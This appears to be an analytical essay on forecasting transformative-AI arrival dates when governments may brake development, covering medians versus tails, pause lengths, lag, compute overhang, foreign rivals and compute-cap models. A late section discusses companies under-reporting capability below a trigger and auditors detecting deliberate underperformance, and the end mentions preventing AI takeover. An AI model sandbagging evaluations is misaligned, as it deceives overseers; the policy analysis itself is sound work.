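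If a brake arrives s years after capability passes 20, there are still 2/3 − s years of normal progress to go. That progress now takes four times as long, which adds three times its normal duration to the arrival time:

T = 2 + 3 × (2/3 − s) = 4 − 3s

An immediate brake puts arrival at 4.0 years, the latest possible, and a brake that comes four months after the trigger puts it at 3.0 years. The mean over all cases, braked and unbraked, is about 2.5 years. But the median is still 2.0 years, the same as without any brake, because slightly more than half the cases are unbraked.

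If the brake is instead a permanent halt, AI never reaches level 30 in 49 per cent of cases. The median still doesn't move, because in the other 51 per cent AI reaches level 30 by the end of the second year.

Statisticians have long used models in which an event may never happen. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models of when a process first reaches a boundary, and give the examples of a share price that never reaches $100 and a marriage that never ends in divorce. In medicine, the proportion of patients for whom the event never happens is called the cure rate. Lee and Whitmore connect it to competing risks, where any of several possible events could happen first. A permanent halt and the arrival of transformative AI are competing risks, since whichever comes first rules out the other.

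The median in this example can jump with a small change in the hazard of a moratorium. It stays at 2.0 years for any hazard up to 1.04 a year. Just above that, more than half the cases end in a permanent halt and the median becomes "never". A forecast that gave only the median would therefore report two years at a hazard of 1.00 and "never" at 1.05, although no forecaster could estimate the hazard accurately enough to tell the two apart.

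Uncertainty about the pace makes the median less extreme. Suppose paces of 10, 15 and 30 points a year are again equally likely, and the hazard rate of a permanent halt is 1 per year above level 20.

| Pace (points a year) | Arrival if no halt comes | Chance that a halt comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 63 per cent |
| 15 | 2 years | 49 per cent |
| 30 | 1 year | 28 per cent |

AI never arrives in 47 per cent of cases. The chance that it has arrived is 41 per cent after two years and 53 per cent after three, so the median moves from two years to three. If the brake only cuts the pace to a quarter, the median stays at 2.0 years, but the 90th percentile moves from 3.0 to 4.9 years.

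The halt also lowers the average arrival time in cases where AI does arrive, from 2.0 years to 1.8. This drop is misleading because no case has become faster. The halt stops slow development more often than fast development, so fast cases make up a larger share of those that remain. With a per-step hazard, the average would stay at 2.0.

### What a median leaves out

People who casually state a timeline often don't specify which summary of the distribution they are giving. The LessWrong post *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* points out that any chance of AI never arriving, for example because of an indefinite ban, makes the ordinary mean infinite or undefined. It suggests that most people who say "two years" are giving the median, though some may be giving the average over cases where AI does arrive. It recommends naming the measure and stating the probability of "never" if it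 is more than negligible.

Some forecasts refer to neither of these. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be even less sensitive to regulation than the median. A brake that affected 60 per cent of cases and spread their arrivals evenly over the next 20 years would leave the most likely year unchanged.

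The table gives several summaries of the second example, in which the pace is known to be 15 points a year. The restricted mean counts any arrival after five years, or no arrival, as five years.

| Measure | No brake | Possible brake to a quarter of the pace | Possible permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Mean | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | infinite |
| Mean of the cases that arrive | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
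| Restricted mean over five years | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 75th percentile | 2.0 years | 3.1 years | never |
| Chance of arrival within three years | 100 per cent | 72 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Chance of never arriving | 0 | 0 | 49 per cent |

The median is the same in all three columns, so it does not distinguish them. The mean of the cases in which the capability arrives is more misleading, because it makes a permanent halt look like no brake and milder than a partial slowdown.

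Cancer researchers have the same problem with long-term survivors. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould learned in 1982 that he had a rare cancer with a median survival of eight months. Half of patients live longer than the median, which doesn't show how much longer. Gould (1985), in *The Median Isn't the Message*, suspected that most people without training in statistics would take a median of eight months to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months".

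*Analysis of Survival Curves* (Damuzzo, Agnoletto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a trial in advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Median survival was 11.2 months for patients who received the drug ipilimumab with chemotherapy, and 9.1 months for those who received chemotherapy and a placebo. The gain in the median was only about two months, but 18.2 per cent of the ipilimumab group were alive after five years, compared with 8.8 per cent of the placebo group. The main benefit was to a minority of patients, so it had little effect on the median.

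Damuzzo and colleagues compare two remedies. One is to report survival at a "milestone", a date chosen in advance. The other is to measure the area under the survival curve, which gives the average survival time up to the end of the study, known as the restricted mean. In the melanoma trial, this average was 23.1 months with ipilimumab and 16.1 without, a much larger difference than the one between the medians. The equivalent measures for AI are the chance of arrival by a stated date and the restricted mean time to arrival.

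They also propose dividing the area by the median and treating a ratio above 1 as a sign of long-term survivors. That test is too generous, because the mean is 1.44 times the median even when patients die at a constant rate and there are no long-term survivors. In the running example, the ratio is 1.27 for the partial brake and 1.73 for the permanent halt over five years. A forecaster would learn more from the chance of "never" than from either ratio.

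The restricted mean can also be more precise than the median. In *Assessment of Median and Mean Survival Time in Cancer Clinical Trials*, Das, Lin and colleagues (2023) reconstructed patient data for 203 comparisons from large cancer trials. The confidence interval for the median was typically 34 per cent wider than the one for the restricted mean. They could not calculate a median for 113 other trials, probably because at least one group had not reached its median survival. A timeline forecast also has no median date if more than half its simulated cases end in a permanent halt.

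Precision matters less for a timeline model, since the forecaster can run more simulations. It is more useful that the restricted mean takes account of every case up to the cut-off. However, the forecaster has to choose and report the cut-off. With a cut-off of ten years instead of five, the permanent halt in the running example would have a restricted mean of 5.9 years.

A forecast of AI in the near future can have the same median with or without a policy brake. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at 80 per cent without a slowdown, and expects a slowdown to prevent it in 30 per cent of those cases. The chance falls to 56 per cent, so the median is still no later than 2027. But the chance of later arrival, or none, rises from 20 to 44 per cent, a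 large difference for anyone estimating how long safety researchers or governments might have to prepare.

To show the effect of a brake, a forecaster should report the chance of arrival by several dates, at least one late percentile and the chance of never arriving. Publishing the same figures without the brake would also help readers see how much of the tail comes from policy and how much from doubts about the technology.

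### Pauses of unknown length

Most pauses would presumably end, but nobody knows when. In the simplest model, a pause ends at a constant rate r, so the chance it lasts longer than t years is exp(−r × t). If r is 1 a year, the average pause lasts a year and very long ones are extremely rare.

A forecaster is unlikely to know r. An emergency order might collapse within months, while an international treaty might last for decades. One way to represent this doubt is to draw r from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. It has a shape k, which is larger when the forecaster is more certain of r, and a second parameter θ, measured in years here. Averaging the exponential formula over all the possible values of r gives

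P(pause lasts longer than t) = (1 + t/θ)^(−k)

This is a power law. With k = 2, doubling the length of an already long pause divides its probability by about four. Under the exponential formula with r = 1, each additional year divides the probability by 2.7, which soon makes long pauses practically impossible.

The table compares the two for pauses that last a year on average, with k = 2 and θ = 1 for the uncertain rate.

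| Length of pause | Known rate of ending | Uncertain rate of ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 year | 1 year |
| Median | 8 months | 5 months |
| Chance of more than 1 year | 37 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Chance of more than 5 years | 0.7 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Chance of more than 10 years | 0.005 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Uncertainty about the length of a pause makes the typical pause shorter but raises the chance of one lasting more than ten years by a factor of about 180. A forecaster who looked only at the median would conclude that this uncertainty brings AI closer, and would miss the higher chance of a long delay.

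The tail is long because a pause that has already lasted for years probably has a low rate of ending. With a known rate of 1 a year, the expected remaining time is one year, however long the pause has lasted. With the uncertain rate, the expected remaining time rises from one year at the start to six years once the pause has lasted for five.

If the forecaster is even less certain and sets k to 1, the average pause length becomes infinite, although every pause eventually ends. The mean arrival date can therefore be infinite even in a model without a permanent halt, but the median and the restricted mean remain finite.

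The power law assumes that r can be arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster who is sure that r is at least 0.5 a year, perhaps because elections regularly replace the government, should expect the probability of a long pause to eventually fall exponentially with its length. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it needs a different model from an open-ended moratorium, because its chance of ending is concentrated on the renewal date.

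A pause could also end through negotiation. Lee and Whitmore describe a 1972 model by Lancaster in which an industrial strike ends when the distance between management and labour reaches zero. The distance changes at random around an average trend. If governments and AI companies were gradually moving towards agreement on safeguards, this model would make every pause end. If they were drifting apart, the chance of ever agreeing would be

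P(agreement) = exp(−2 × initial distance × speed of drifting apart / variance of the fluctuations per year)

With an initial distance of 1 unit, a drift of 0.5 units a year and a variance of 1, the chance that the pause ever ends is 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance that it is permanent. The units are arbitrary, and no one has measured such a distance for AI policy. But the model shows how a pause that governments intended to be temporary could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

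### Plateaus in epidemics

Epidemiologists have modelled a similar feedback, in which people take more precautions as a disease kills more of them. In many American states, COVID-19 deaths fell slowly or stayed at a plateau, although some influential forecasts in the first months of the pandemic had assumed they would fall as quickly as they had risen. *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's reactions to deaths could explain this.

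In their model, precautions divide the rate of transmission by

1 + (deaths per day / critical number of deaths per day)^k

where k now measures how sharply people react. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if no one took precautions. The epidemic stops growing when the divisor reaches 3. With a critical number of 50 deaths a day in a population of 10 million, that happens at 100 deaths a day if k is 1, and at about 71 if k is 2. Above that level people become more careful and deaths fall, while below it they relax and deaths rise. The result is a long plateau, even though most of the population has never had the disease. When Weitz and colleagues added a delay between infection and death, the plateau turned into oscillations, which became larger as the delay grew.

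The plateau resembles the pile-up of capability between the trigger level and the transformative level. In both cases, the response strengthens as the danger grows, which holds the danger for a long time near the level where the response takes effect. A forecaster who ignored the response would expect the danger to pass through that level quickly.

The comparison with epidemics is limited because capability doesn't fall when development slows. Suppose governments slow AI progress by a factor of 1 + (c/20)², the epidemic formula with capability c in place of deaths. In the running example, capability then grows by 7.5 points a year at level 20 and 4.6 at level 30. It reaches level 30 after 3.5 years instead of 2, and keeps rising. An epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person, but AI improves as long as researchers make any progress, so capability levels off only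 if development stops completely.

The number of AI incidents per month is a closer equivalent to daily deaths, because it can fall as well as rise. If governments tightened restrictions on use when incidents rose and relaxed them when incidents fell, the number of incidents could level off, though capability might keep rising. A forecaster who saw a steady incident rate could then wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving.

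The two patterns also differ in that an epidemic plateau happens over time in one place, whereas the pile-up in the first example is a concentration of possible futures on a single date. Only one of those futures can occur, so observing a single slowdown in capability could not confirm the pile-up. A slowdown soon after capability reaches the trigger level would still be evidence for the brake that causes the pile-up.

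Even for epidemics, the simple feedback model was partly wrong. It predicts that people will become more cautious until deaths peak, but when Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with data on people's movements in 17 states, they found that in most of them people began to move around more before the peak. A version of the model in which people grow tired of precautions could reproduce this, and it fit best when people also made lasting changes that lowered the risk of each contact, such as wearing masks. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) also finds in simulations that a stronger response delays and lowers later waves, while fatigue has the opposite effect.

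Governments might similarly relax a brake on AI while capability is still rising. In the running example, governments are certain to apply a brake that cuts progress to a quarter of the normal pace, which delays arrival from 2 years to 4 if it stays in force. If they abandon it after a year, when capability is at 23.75, the remaining 6.25 points take five months at the normal pace. AI then arrives after 2.75 years, and most of the pile-up that the forecaster expected in years three and four never happens.

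## Why a triggered brake may come too late or wear off

The brake in the last section produced a pile-up of capability and a long tail of late arrival dates because it took effect at once, stayed in force and applied to every developer. Real laws are slow to take effect, and unused progress can build up behind a restriction. A government can restrict only the companies it governs, and those companies may behave differently as they approach the trigger.

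### Response lag

The response lag is the time between capability crossing the trigger level and the brake taking effect. In the running example, a brake with a lag of eight months or more at 15 points a year, or four months or more at 30, can't delay arrival at all, however strict it is. To matter, a brake needs a trigger below

30 − pace × lag

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, from three members of the US House of Representatives, as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development, because it would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's AI capabilities may grow. But most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. At 15 points a year, AI gains 22.5 points in that time, so Congress would have to pass the bill before capability reached level 7.5, in month 6. At 30 points a year, AI gains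 45 points, and Congress would have had to pass it six months ago.

Shorter lags also matter. Suppose that once capability passes level 20, governments decide on a brake at a hazard rate of 1 per year, or 1/15 per capability point, and the decision takes effect after a lag. The table gives the chance that the brake takes effect before capability reaches level 30.

| Lag | 15 points a year, either hazard | 30 points a year, per-month hazard | 30 points a year, per-step hazard |
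|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 per cent | 28 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 3 months | 34 per cent | 8 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 6 months | 15 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a three-month lag, doubling the pace cuts the chance from 34 to 15 per cent even under a per-step hazard, because AI gains twice as many points while governments put their decision into effect. A forecaster who includes a lag therefore has to account for the pace, whichever hazard applies.

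A lag has less effect on the long tail. If governments are certain to cut progress to a quarter of its normal pace at level 20, each month of lag shortens the delay by three months, because AI advances as far in that month as it would in four under the brake. A four-month lag therefore reduces the delay from three years to two at 10 points a year, from two years to one at 15, and from one year to nothing at 30, the fastest case. The gap between the earliest and latest arrivals is still four years.

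In that case, capability could rise faster than 30 points a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, and estimates that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times. If that began at level 20 in the running example, capability would reach 30 in less than three months at three times the normal pace, and in 24 days at ten times.

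Presidents and ministers can act faster than legislatures. President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies 30 or 60 days for many of their tasks. However, it does not compel companies to share information about their models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it invites companies to give the government access 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, and expressly rules out licensing.

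By mid-October the administration was nevertheless operating what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system, although it had not published the framework and outsiders did not know which models it covered. The government had thus taken about six months to respond to an alarming model with something like a licence. In the running example, a six-month lag leaves two months before level 30 at the slower pace and none at the faster one. The licence controls releases, so it may also do little to slow development.

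The 2026 record shows how fast one administration chose to act, and a more worried one might act much faster. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could slow its AI companies today with little setup time. The simplest order would make them use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training better models.

Legislators can also shorten the lag by creating a power before anyone needs it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The remaining lag is the time it takes to convince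 officials of the danger, which could be long. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than the driver expects.

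An anticipatory rule would use a forecast as its trigger. Suppose governments act when level 30 is a year away at the current pace. They then act at level 15 if capability grows by 15 points a year, and immediately if it grows by 30. They will act too late if they underestimate the pace. If officials believe it is 15 points a year when it is really 29, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, they will act at level 15 with about six months left instead of twelve.

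### Overhang

An overhang is unused computing power or research progress that builds up while a brake is in force and speeds development afterwards. Suppose governments hold capability at level 20 for a year, from month 16 to month 28, and development then resumes at double its old pace. The next 10 points take four months instead of eight, so AI reaches level 30 in month 32, only eight months later than it would have without the one-year hold.

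The delay depends on how far the transformative level is from the level of the hold, and on the pace afterwards.

| Pace after the one-year hold | Delay at level 30 | Delay at level 40 | Delay at level 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 15 points a year | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 30 points a year | 8 months | 4 months | none |

At double pace, development makes up all the lost ground within a year after the hold ends, so an early hold might have no effect on a distant milestone. It can also leave less time for safety work when that work is most useful. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that safety work achieves most in a "critical window" just before the dangerous capabilities, when researchers can study systems that resemble the ones they fear. If that window runs from level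 25 to level 30, AI normally spends four months in it. After the hold it spends only two, because development is running at double pace and all the extra time was spent at level 20. felipecalerof therefore prefers a cap on computing power that rises slowly through the window, rather than a short, complete pause before it.

How much progress builds up depends on what the brake restricts. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that governments should slow software research as well as training runs. If they delay only the training runs, researchers continue to find better algorithms that nobody is yet allowed to use at full scale. This "software overhang" could cause a burst of progress when governments approve new runs, and in the meantime China or others could steal the algorithms.

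Suppose, as before, that 5 of the 15 points a year come from software and 10 from larger training runs. If only software progress accumulates during the hold, capability jumps from 20 to 25 when the hold ends in month 28 and reaches the transformative level of 30 in month 32, eight months late. If companies also keep buying chips and can use them all at once, capability jumps to 35 when the hold ends, passing the transformative level only four months late.

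These calculations treat software and computing power as separate, which may be wrong. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models software progress as depending only on the computing power available for experiments, so a brake on all computing power slows software too. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* adds that much of the measured improvement may come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. A brake that kept runs small would limit the benefit of those innovations, so less improvement would accumulate.

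Slowing software progress can also backfire. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that, if transformative AI is close, a pause in software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of later progress, because reducing one kind of overhang increases another. While algorithms stand still, chips keep improving and investment keeps growing, so companies could run more AI researchers at the start of a later acceleration. This does not refute Lifland, who is mainly concerned with rules that leave software research unrestricted, but it suggests that slowing any single input lets some overhang build up in the others.

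AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from a research group that studies the future of AI, lists four questions on which the issue depends:

- After a pause, does a company catch up to where it would have been, or merely resume at its old rate?
- Does the restriction end suddenly, through repeal, expiry, a court ruling or evasion, or do governments lift it gradually?
- How much does AI progress itself feed further progress, through revenue, investment, talent and research tools?
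- How much worse is delayed but rapid progress than steady progress?

The last matters for deciding whether to impose a brake, but not for forecasting dates. AI Impacts puts the answer to the catch-up question somewhere between the two extremes. The feedback effects make a full catch-up less likely, because a company paused for a year also misses a year of revenue and of experience with larger systems.

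History gives little support for a strong overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed in 1963 with the first jet-powered record, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

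The same article suggests that overhang is rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban also drives away investors and talent, and reduces demand for the technology's inputs, which then improve more slowly. The article concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. That corresponds to a delay of 12 months or more in the table.

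The comparison with land speed records is limited because few people spend heavily on them, whereas AI companies would have billions of dollars and many chips ready to use when a pause ended. A brief pause would also give investors less reason to leave. A forecaster could reasonably give most weight to progress resuming at about the old pace and some to a doubling.

An overhang can weaken a brake even before governments lift the brake. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each gains more from breaking the rule. felipecalerof notes that a tax on computing power also weakens over time, because companies become willing to pay more. Suppose a brake cuts progress to a quarter of its normal pace in month 16, then weakens steadily until it has no effect two years later. AI would reach level 30 in month 32. If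 the brake kept its full strength, AI would reach that level in month 48, so the weakening removes two-thirds of the delay.

### Rivals outside the brake

A brake in one country doesn't bind companies elsewhere. Suppose the leader's government halts development at level 20 in month 16, when a foreign rival is six months (7.5 points) behind. If the rival continues at the normal pace of 15 points a year, it reaches level 30 in month 30. Even a permanent halt would therefore delay transformative AI by only six months.

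A rival that learns from the leader will slow down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. At this slower pace, the rival in the running example would take twelve months instead of six to gain its 7.5 points. If the leader resumes at full speed when the rival catches up in month 28, AI arrives in month 36, a year late. The AI Futures Project likewise expects a purely American slowdown to gain "at most a year or so".

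If rivals cap every delay from the strong brake at level 20 at one year, AI progressing at 10, 15 or 30 points a year arrives after four, three or two years. The gap between the earliest and latest arrivals shrinks from four years to two, and the distribution is the same as with a fixed one-year delay. A forecaster who expects only the US to act, and expects it to speed up again when China catches up, could therefore use a fixed delay with little loss of accuracy. A national halt also can't justify a high probability that AI never arrives, unless the rival stops too.

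In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US could slow down for longer than its lead of a few months would suggest, because its main advantage is computing power. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the US used up its lead, it could still match China's speed with a fraction of its computing power and devote the rest to safety, security and deployment.

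In the running example, the leader therefore need not return to full speed in month 28. A rival at the same level would progress at 15/1.9, or about 7.9 points a year, and the leader could match that for the last 10 points. AI would then arrive in month 43, about 19 months late instead of 12. The extra seven months depend on how efficiently companies turn computing power into research, and Parrack calls the analysis preliminary. Parrack also considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, export controls on chips might fail, or the US might misjudge its lead and fall behind.

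Slowing down might also set the leader back less than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. If China can steal whatever they build, racing ahead gives the US little lasting advantage, while a slower pace would leave time to improve security. These are good reasons for a government to impose a brake and keep it longer, but a government worried about China may not find them convincing.

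An international agreement would remove the cap. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could gain years and potentially decades, but would take longer to set up, which lengthens the response lag. It could also leave enough computing power unused to cause very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. The brakes that best withstand competition from rivals may therefore create the largest overhang of unused computing power.

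### Behaviour near the threshold

Announcing a trigger can bring transformative AI forward if the brake never comes, because companies that know where the trigger is have a reason to hurry before they reach it. Suppose developers double their pace between levels 15 and 20, so that capability reaches 20 in month 14 instead of month 16. If governments then cut progress to a quarter of its original pace, AI reaches level 30 in month 46 instead of month 48. If governments do nothing, it reaches level 30 in month 22, two months earlier than if nobody had proposed a brake.

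Companies also have a reason to report results just under the trigger. The AI Futures Project expects some companies to try to influence whichever capability measure a regulator uses. Suppose there are five AI systems at each capability point, and developers report every system whose true level is between 20 and 23 as just below 20.

| Capability | Systems by true level | Systems by reported level |
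|---|---|---|
| 18 to 19 | 5 | 5 |
| 19 to 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 to 23 | 15 | 0 |
| 23 to 24 | 5 | 5 |

The reported scores bunch below the trigger, although the true scores are evenly spread. A forecaster could mistake this for the bunching that a working brake causes. The location helps to tell them apart, because a brake that slows progress causes bunching above level 20 and under-reporting causes it below.

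Under-reporting also works like a response lag. At 15 points a year, true capability takes 2.4 months to rise from 20 to 23, so the brake starts 2.4 months late. If the brake cuts progress to a quarter of its usual speed, the delay it causes falls from 24 months to about 17. At 30 points a year, the delay falls from 12 months to about 8. The loss is 30 per cent at both speeds because the understatement is fixed at 3 points. A legal start-up period lasts a fixed number of months instead, so it removes a larger share of the delay when progress is fast.

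Scores can understate capability even if nobody misreports a result. Westover points out that a rule against dangerous deployments discourages companies from releasing models or running them on tasks where they might behave badly. Outsiders would then see less of what the best systems can do and might feel safer than they should.

Regulators can limit these effects. The AI Futures Project recommends keeping some benchmarks private and letting independent evaluators test models that companies use only internally, and thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance. It also proposes rules that don't depend on a score, such as letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. A model whose training ended nine months ago would be about 11 points behind the newest one if capability grows by 15 points a year, and 22.5 points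 behind if it grows by 30, so the restriction tightens automatically as progress accelerates. Another example, from Lifland, is a constant cap on the share of computing power that goes into AI research. Once either rule is in force, a company gains nothing by keeping its reported capability low, although it could still do so beforehand to make the rule seem unnecessary.

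## Models that already contain a brake

Modellers have already calculated how far some of these rules would slow AI. In almost every case, they choose when the brake begins and what it restricts, and the model calculates the resulting delay. None of their models estimates how the probability of a brake depends on capability. A trigger function needs both that probability and the size of the slowdown, and these models can supply the slowdown for a given rule.

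### Conditional and unconditional pacing

The AI Futures Project calls such rules "pacing", meaning any intervention that delays AI of a given capability. Lifland classifies them by whether the slowdown depends on a condition. Unconditional pacing applies the same restriction throughout, such as a 10 per cent cap on the share of computing power that a company may use for AI research. Conditional pacing applies only in certain circumstances, such as when a risk assessment is bad or a capability exceeds a set level. It could therefore bind one company but not another, or the same company one week but not the next. Lifland calls pacing quasi-conditional if regulators adjust the restriction as they go, without announcing the rule in advance.

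Conditional pacing is much closer to a trigger function than to a conditional forecast, but it leaves out the probability that governments will adopt the rule.

Even an unconditional rule needs a starting point, which the modeller can set as a date or a capability level. Suppose a rule in the running example halves the pace from month 12. If capability grows by 15 points a year, it is at 15 by month 12, and the rule delays arrival by a year. If it grows by 30 points a year, it has already reached 30 and the rule has no effect. If the rule instead starts when capability reaches 15, it delays arrival by 12 months at the slower pace and by 6 at the faster one. Several of the results below assume a start in January 2027, so they would overstate the delay if AI were further ahead by then than the modellers expected.

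### From a compute limit to a brake factor

Most pacing rules limit computing power, and a forecaster has to convert that limit into a brake factor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula for how fast a company's software improves:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour, which includes both people and AI systems, comes up with ideas and writes the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. If labour stays the same, halving research compute cuts the rate of progress to 73 per cent of its previous level (0.5^0.45). Gan uses a similar rule for capability as a whole, in which the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research.

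| Research compute that remains | Brake factor, exponent of 0.45 | Brake factor, exponent of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| A quarter | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| A tenth | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The exponent affects more than the size of the brake. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more research compute, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's guess of about 80 per cent to less than half. If so, a cap on research compute would undo more of the recent acceleration than METR's guess implies.

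Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model give a much stronger brake. Cutting a company's research compute to a tenth made progress about six times slower in the median case (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8). That is a brake factor of about 0.17, half the figure in the table. In these simulations the company is also limited to smaller training runs, so it needs better algorithms to reach any given capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. The comparison holds compute constant after the cut, whereas real companies would probably keep buying chips.

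In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the growth rate of compute matters more than the amount. The paper measures capability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and both this length and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper derives that if algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, the growth rate of task length must be proportional to that of compute. A rule that halved the growth rate of all research compute would then halve the growth rate of task length, giving a brake factor of 0.5.

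In the same model, the size of the slowdown depends on which compute governments restrict. If larger training runs again supply 10 of the 15 points a year in the running example, freezing their size gives a brake factor of one-third. Freezing experimental compute as well eventually brings the factor to zero.

The researchers checked one prediction of this model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Task length rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in both families. The researchers call this consistent with the theory but not decisive. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the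 time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years. Spending causes this slowdown, but a law with the same effect on compute would cause the same delay.

Their rule is least reliable in the period that most concerns the AI Futures Project. It excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough for progress to accelerate without more compute. If that loop exists, slower compute growth would slow progress less than proportionally.

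### Compute caps in the AI Futures Model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used its model to test a rule that would require a company to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5 per cent for improving capability. The modellers assumed that some of the safety research would also improve capability, with the same effect as spending another 5 per cent of compute on it. The rule starts at the Automated Coder milestone, so it slows only takeoff, the period from that milestone to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The modellers assumed that it would start on time, but they warn in the same proposal that it might not, because a government could change its mind.

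They concluded that a constant share adds most of its extra time at relatively low capability. They would prefer that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. Gan's version of takeoff shows how this happens. Capability rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which takes 18 months if half of all compute goes into capability research. Total compute doubles every six months. Gan's compute floors leave 7.7 per cent for capability research, which makes takeoff exactly a year longer. The brake factors below compare the slowed company with an unrestricted one at the same capability.

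| Capability | Month at full speed | Month under the floors | Delay so far | Brake factor at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 12.5 | 6.5 months | 0.57 |
| 0.29 | 12 | 21.9 | 9.9 months | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 15.1 | 26.2 | 11.1 months | 0.75 |
| 1 | 18 | 30 | 12 months | 0.79 |

Eleven of the twelve months of delay occur in the lower half of the range. The slowed company has far more chips by the time it reaches each later level, so 7.7 per cent of its compute is a larger amount than it was at the start. A forecaster who represented this rule with a constant brake factor of 0.39 would greatly overestimate the delay, predicting a takeoff of 46 months instead of 30.

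Because compute keeps growing, a moderate cap on the share used for capability research also does little to slow takeoff. In Gan's companion model of competing AI companies, halving that share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1. The companies in the model would jointly prefer a takeoff of 69 months, because they would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. By Gan's formula, a constant share would have to be below 0.1 per cent to make takeoff last that long. A binding common rule would achieve the 69 months, but Gan does not estimate how likely companies or governments are to adopt one.

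The AI Futures Project has since proposed a simpler cap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress they expect once AI automates AI research. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

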